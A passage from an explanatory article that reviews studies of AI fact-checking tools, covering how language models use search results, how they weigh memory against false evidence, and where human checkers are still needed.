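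In the six-day comparison with seven professional fact-checkers, the checkers judged 174 claims, each published within the previous 24 hours, using the evidence available at the time. This avoids much of the hindsight problem, because neither the checkers nor the software could know how a story would end. It also means that the scores measure agreement with the checkers' same-day verdicts, some of which may later prove wrong.

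RealTiCheck's F1 for supported claims was 0.87 on claims where the professional checkers were unanimous, compared with 0.83 on all claims at the 25% threshold. Some of its apparent mistakes were therefore probably on claims the checkers disagreed about, where no detector could agree with every checker.

These are good results, but an F1 for supported claims depends heavily on how many claims are supported. If 71% of them were, a program that always answered "supported" would also have an F1 of 0.83. For a misinformation detector, it matters more how many unsupported claims it catches, and the F1 for supported claims reflects this only through the unsupported claims it wrongly accepts. With 174 claims, differences of a few points are also uncertain.

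Arya and colleagues suggest a strict threshold for routine work, where wrongly marking a claim "supported" does the most harm, and a looser one for emergencies, when missing a true report matters more. A person has to choose between them, because the software can't determine from the evidence which mistake is worse.

### Search results that models don't open

A model may give an outdated answer even when a search engine returns the right page. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied this with 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported among the models they used. The facts include footballers' clubs, company figures, people's deaths and the wording of drug labels. Each has an old value and a current one, so the researchers could identify which answers were out of date.

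They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with its own web search. Then, for each fact, they gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same ten saved search results, which always included the page with the correct answer. The models could read the short extracts, or snippets, in the results or open the pages.

| Model | Correct on open questions | Searches with no page opened | Answers contradicted by the cited page |
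|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own search | 93.5% | 53.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, saved results | 91.8% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4% | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.0% | 64.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.8% | 76.0% | 9.4% |

Search helped a great deal. Without it, Luna answered only 23% of the open questions correctly. When the task was to check a statement, search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 points, depending on the model. DeVerna and colleagues found only moderate gains from search on more than 6,000 older PolitiFact claims. Search may help most where a model's memory is out of date, which could explain the difference. But the two studies also used different models, and it is easier to look up which club a footballer plays for than to establish that a claim is half true.

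The remaining errors were more common when models relied on snippets instead of opening pages. With the saved results, 6.4% of answers were outdated when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. For the open-weight models, the figures for facts about sport were 20.2% and 2.1%.

These comparisons don't prove that reading the page prevents the error, because weaker models may both read less and make more mistakes. Gemma opened far fewer pages than gpt-oss-120b but was about as accurate on open questions. Walters and colleagues provide better evidence from a direct experiment. On 50 claims about sport, Gemma accepted the outdated claim 14 times when it had to open the page itself, and it had opened no page in any of those cases. When the researchers put the same page into its prompt, it accepted none. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 errors in 49 claims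 to 8.

In one failure, in August 2026, Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed the claim, citing an old article on PayPal's own website. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The answer could mislead a user because it gave a confident verdict and cited a respectable source.

To study the errors that remained even with the page in the prompt, the researchers examined the layers of three open-weight models. They gave each model a fact sheet naming a footballer's old club, followed by a page naming the new one, and estimated how strongly each layer favoured either club as the next word. In the failed cases for Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, some later layers favoured the new club, but the old one overtook it just before the final layer. The page had affected the computation, but not enough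 to change the answer. In Gemma, the old club took the lead first and kept it. These results describe how the models failed but don't establish the cause.

Claims that are hours old would be harder than the facts in this test, which had changed up to about six months earlier, giving pages about the change time to appear and rise in the search rankings. The accuracy figures also exclude refusals to answer, and most prompts required a fixed answer line with "cannot verify" as an option. In a separate check, requiring this line reduced Luna's acceptance of false claims by 17.5 points, so people who ask in ordinary prose may get more wrong answers than the main results suggest.

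### When memory and evidence conflict

How much a model relies on its memory when a page contradicts it may depend on how confident it was beforehand. Sun and colleagues therefore recorded the confidence of each of seven models before testing it with false and accurate evidence.

The researchers asked each model for a verdict on each claim repeatedly and counted it as confident about a claim if it gave the same verdict every time. The table shows what five of the models did on claims they were confident about.

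| Model | Kept a correct verdict despite false evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict after accurate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 31% |

Ideally, accurate evidence would change a model's verdict more often than false evidence does. For these confident verdicts, that was clearly true only of DeepSeek-V3. Accurate evidence changed 41% of its wrong verdicts, while false evidence changed 28% of its right ones. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 31% and 70%.

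Higher initial accuracy didn't protect a model from false evidence. Qwen3-32B judged 88% of the claims correctly without evidence, the most of any model, but only 45% were still correct after it read false passages. That was no higher than the figure for DeepSeek-V3, which started with lower accuracy. This is a problem for the view that a language model's stored knowledge is enough once the model is connected to the web, because a false page may override that knowledge.

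Sun and colleagues took 3,995 claims from Wikipedia's record of current events in 2024 and 2025. All the claims dated from after the models' training cutoffs, and the models had got all of them wrong without evidence. They report that the models generally accepted evidence about missing or outdated facts more readily than evidence against a confident error. This is encouraging for the evidence view, since a detector needs search mainly for facts it doesn't have. But every claim was true and came with accurate evidence, so a model that accepted all the evidence it was given would have scored perfectly. The result can't show whether a detector would accept a true report of a resignation and reject a fabricated one on the same day.

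These models are at least one generation old, and newer ones may balance memory and evidence better. The outdated answers that Walters and colleagues found in August 2026 suggest that the problem had become less common but had not disappeared.

### New posts with old evidence

Caulfield's overnight run on 82 photos from X is a practitioner's account, but it gives a better idea than the benchmarks do of what an agent can find for a person. He had first tuned the agent on a couple of hundred examples. One of the 82 photos appeared to show the wrestler and actor John Cena in public in a red floral dress. The agent found the original, which an Australian newspaper had published in February 2023. It showed Cena on a film set in a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. The agent matched the two photos by the sheet of paper in his hand, a truck's tail light and a white car in the background.

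Caulfield had earlier described another of his tools as solid on text but "a bit iffy on images", so the results suggest rapid improvement. However, he built the agent, judged the results himself and chose which cases to show. The agent also couldn't read SynthID, an invisible watermark in some AI-generated images. Caulfield checked for it by hand in a couple of cases, which took about thirty seconds. In one, a picture of President Kennedy having a back brace fastened, the watermark showed that someone had used AI to make or edit the image, but not which part of it.

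Although the posts were new, much of the evidence was years old. Caulfield writes that most fact-checking is finding and reusing earlier work. An agent has a clear advantage at this over a tired person with a search engine. But a genuine photo of an explosion that happened an hour ago may have no earlier copy to find.

### What is left for people to judge

These tests support the evidence view for claims about events that newsrooms have already covered. Search gave models facts they could not have memorised, and RealTiCheck's verdicts often matched those of professionals on claims less than a day old. The view that software can't judge new claims at all is no longer plausible.

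The tests give less support to letting such a system publish verdicts alone. Suppose an operator used GPT-5.2 on LiveFact's headline-day claims, let it label fakes without review and sent every "ambiguous" or empty reply to staff. Of the 1,390 false claims, the model would label 1,157 fake, staff would receive 230, and 3 would pass as real. But another 1,598 claims, more than a third of the total, were ambiguous on that date and should also go to staff, and any that the model labelled fake would be a public mistake.

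For many claims, fact-checkers would need to gather information that a search can't find. If nobody has reported why the restorer painted the angel that way, a journalist can telephone the restorer and ask, and a detector can find the answer once it is published. RealTiCheck did better when it relied on mainstream news, so its verdicts depended partly on reporters having already done this work. A platform that replaced its fact-checkers with a search agent would still need somebody to produce the evidence, which is often the slowest part of checking a claim in the first hours of a story.

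None of this addresses the disagreement over what counts as misinformation. LiveFact's labels follow its creators' rules, RealTiCheck's follow the judgement of seven professionals, and facts such as a footballer's current club are not open to dispute.
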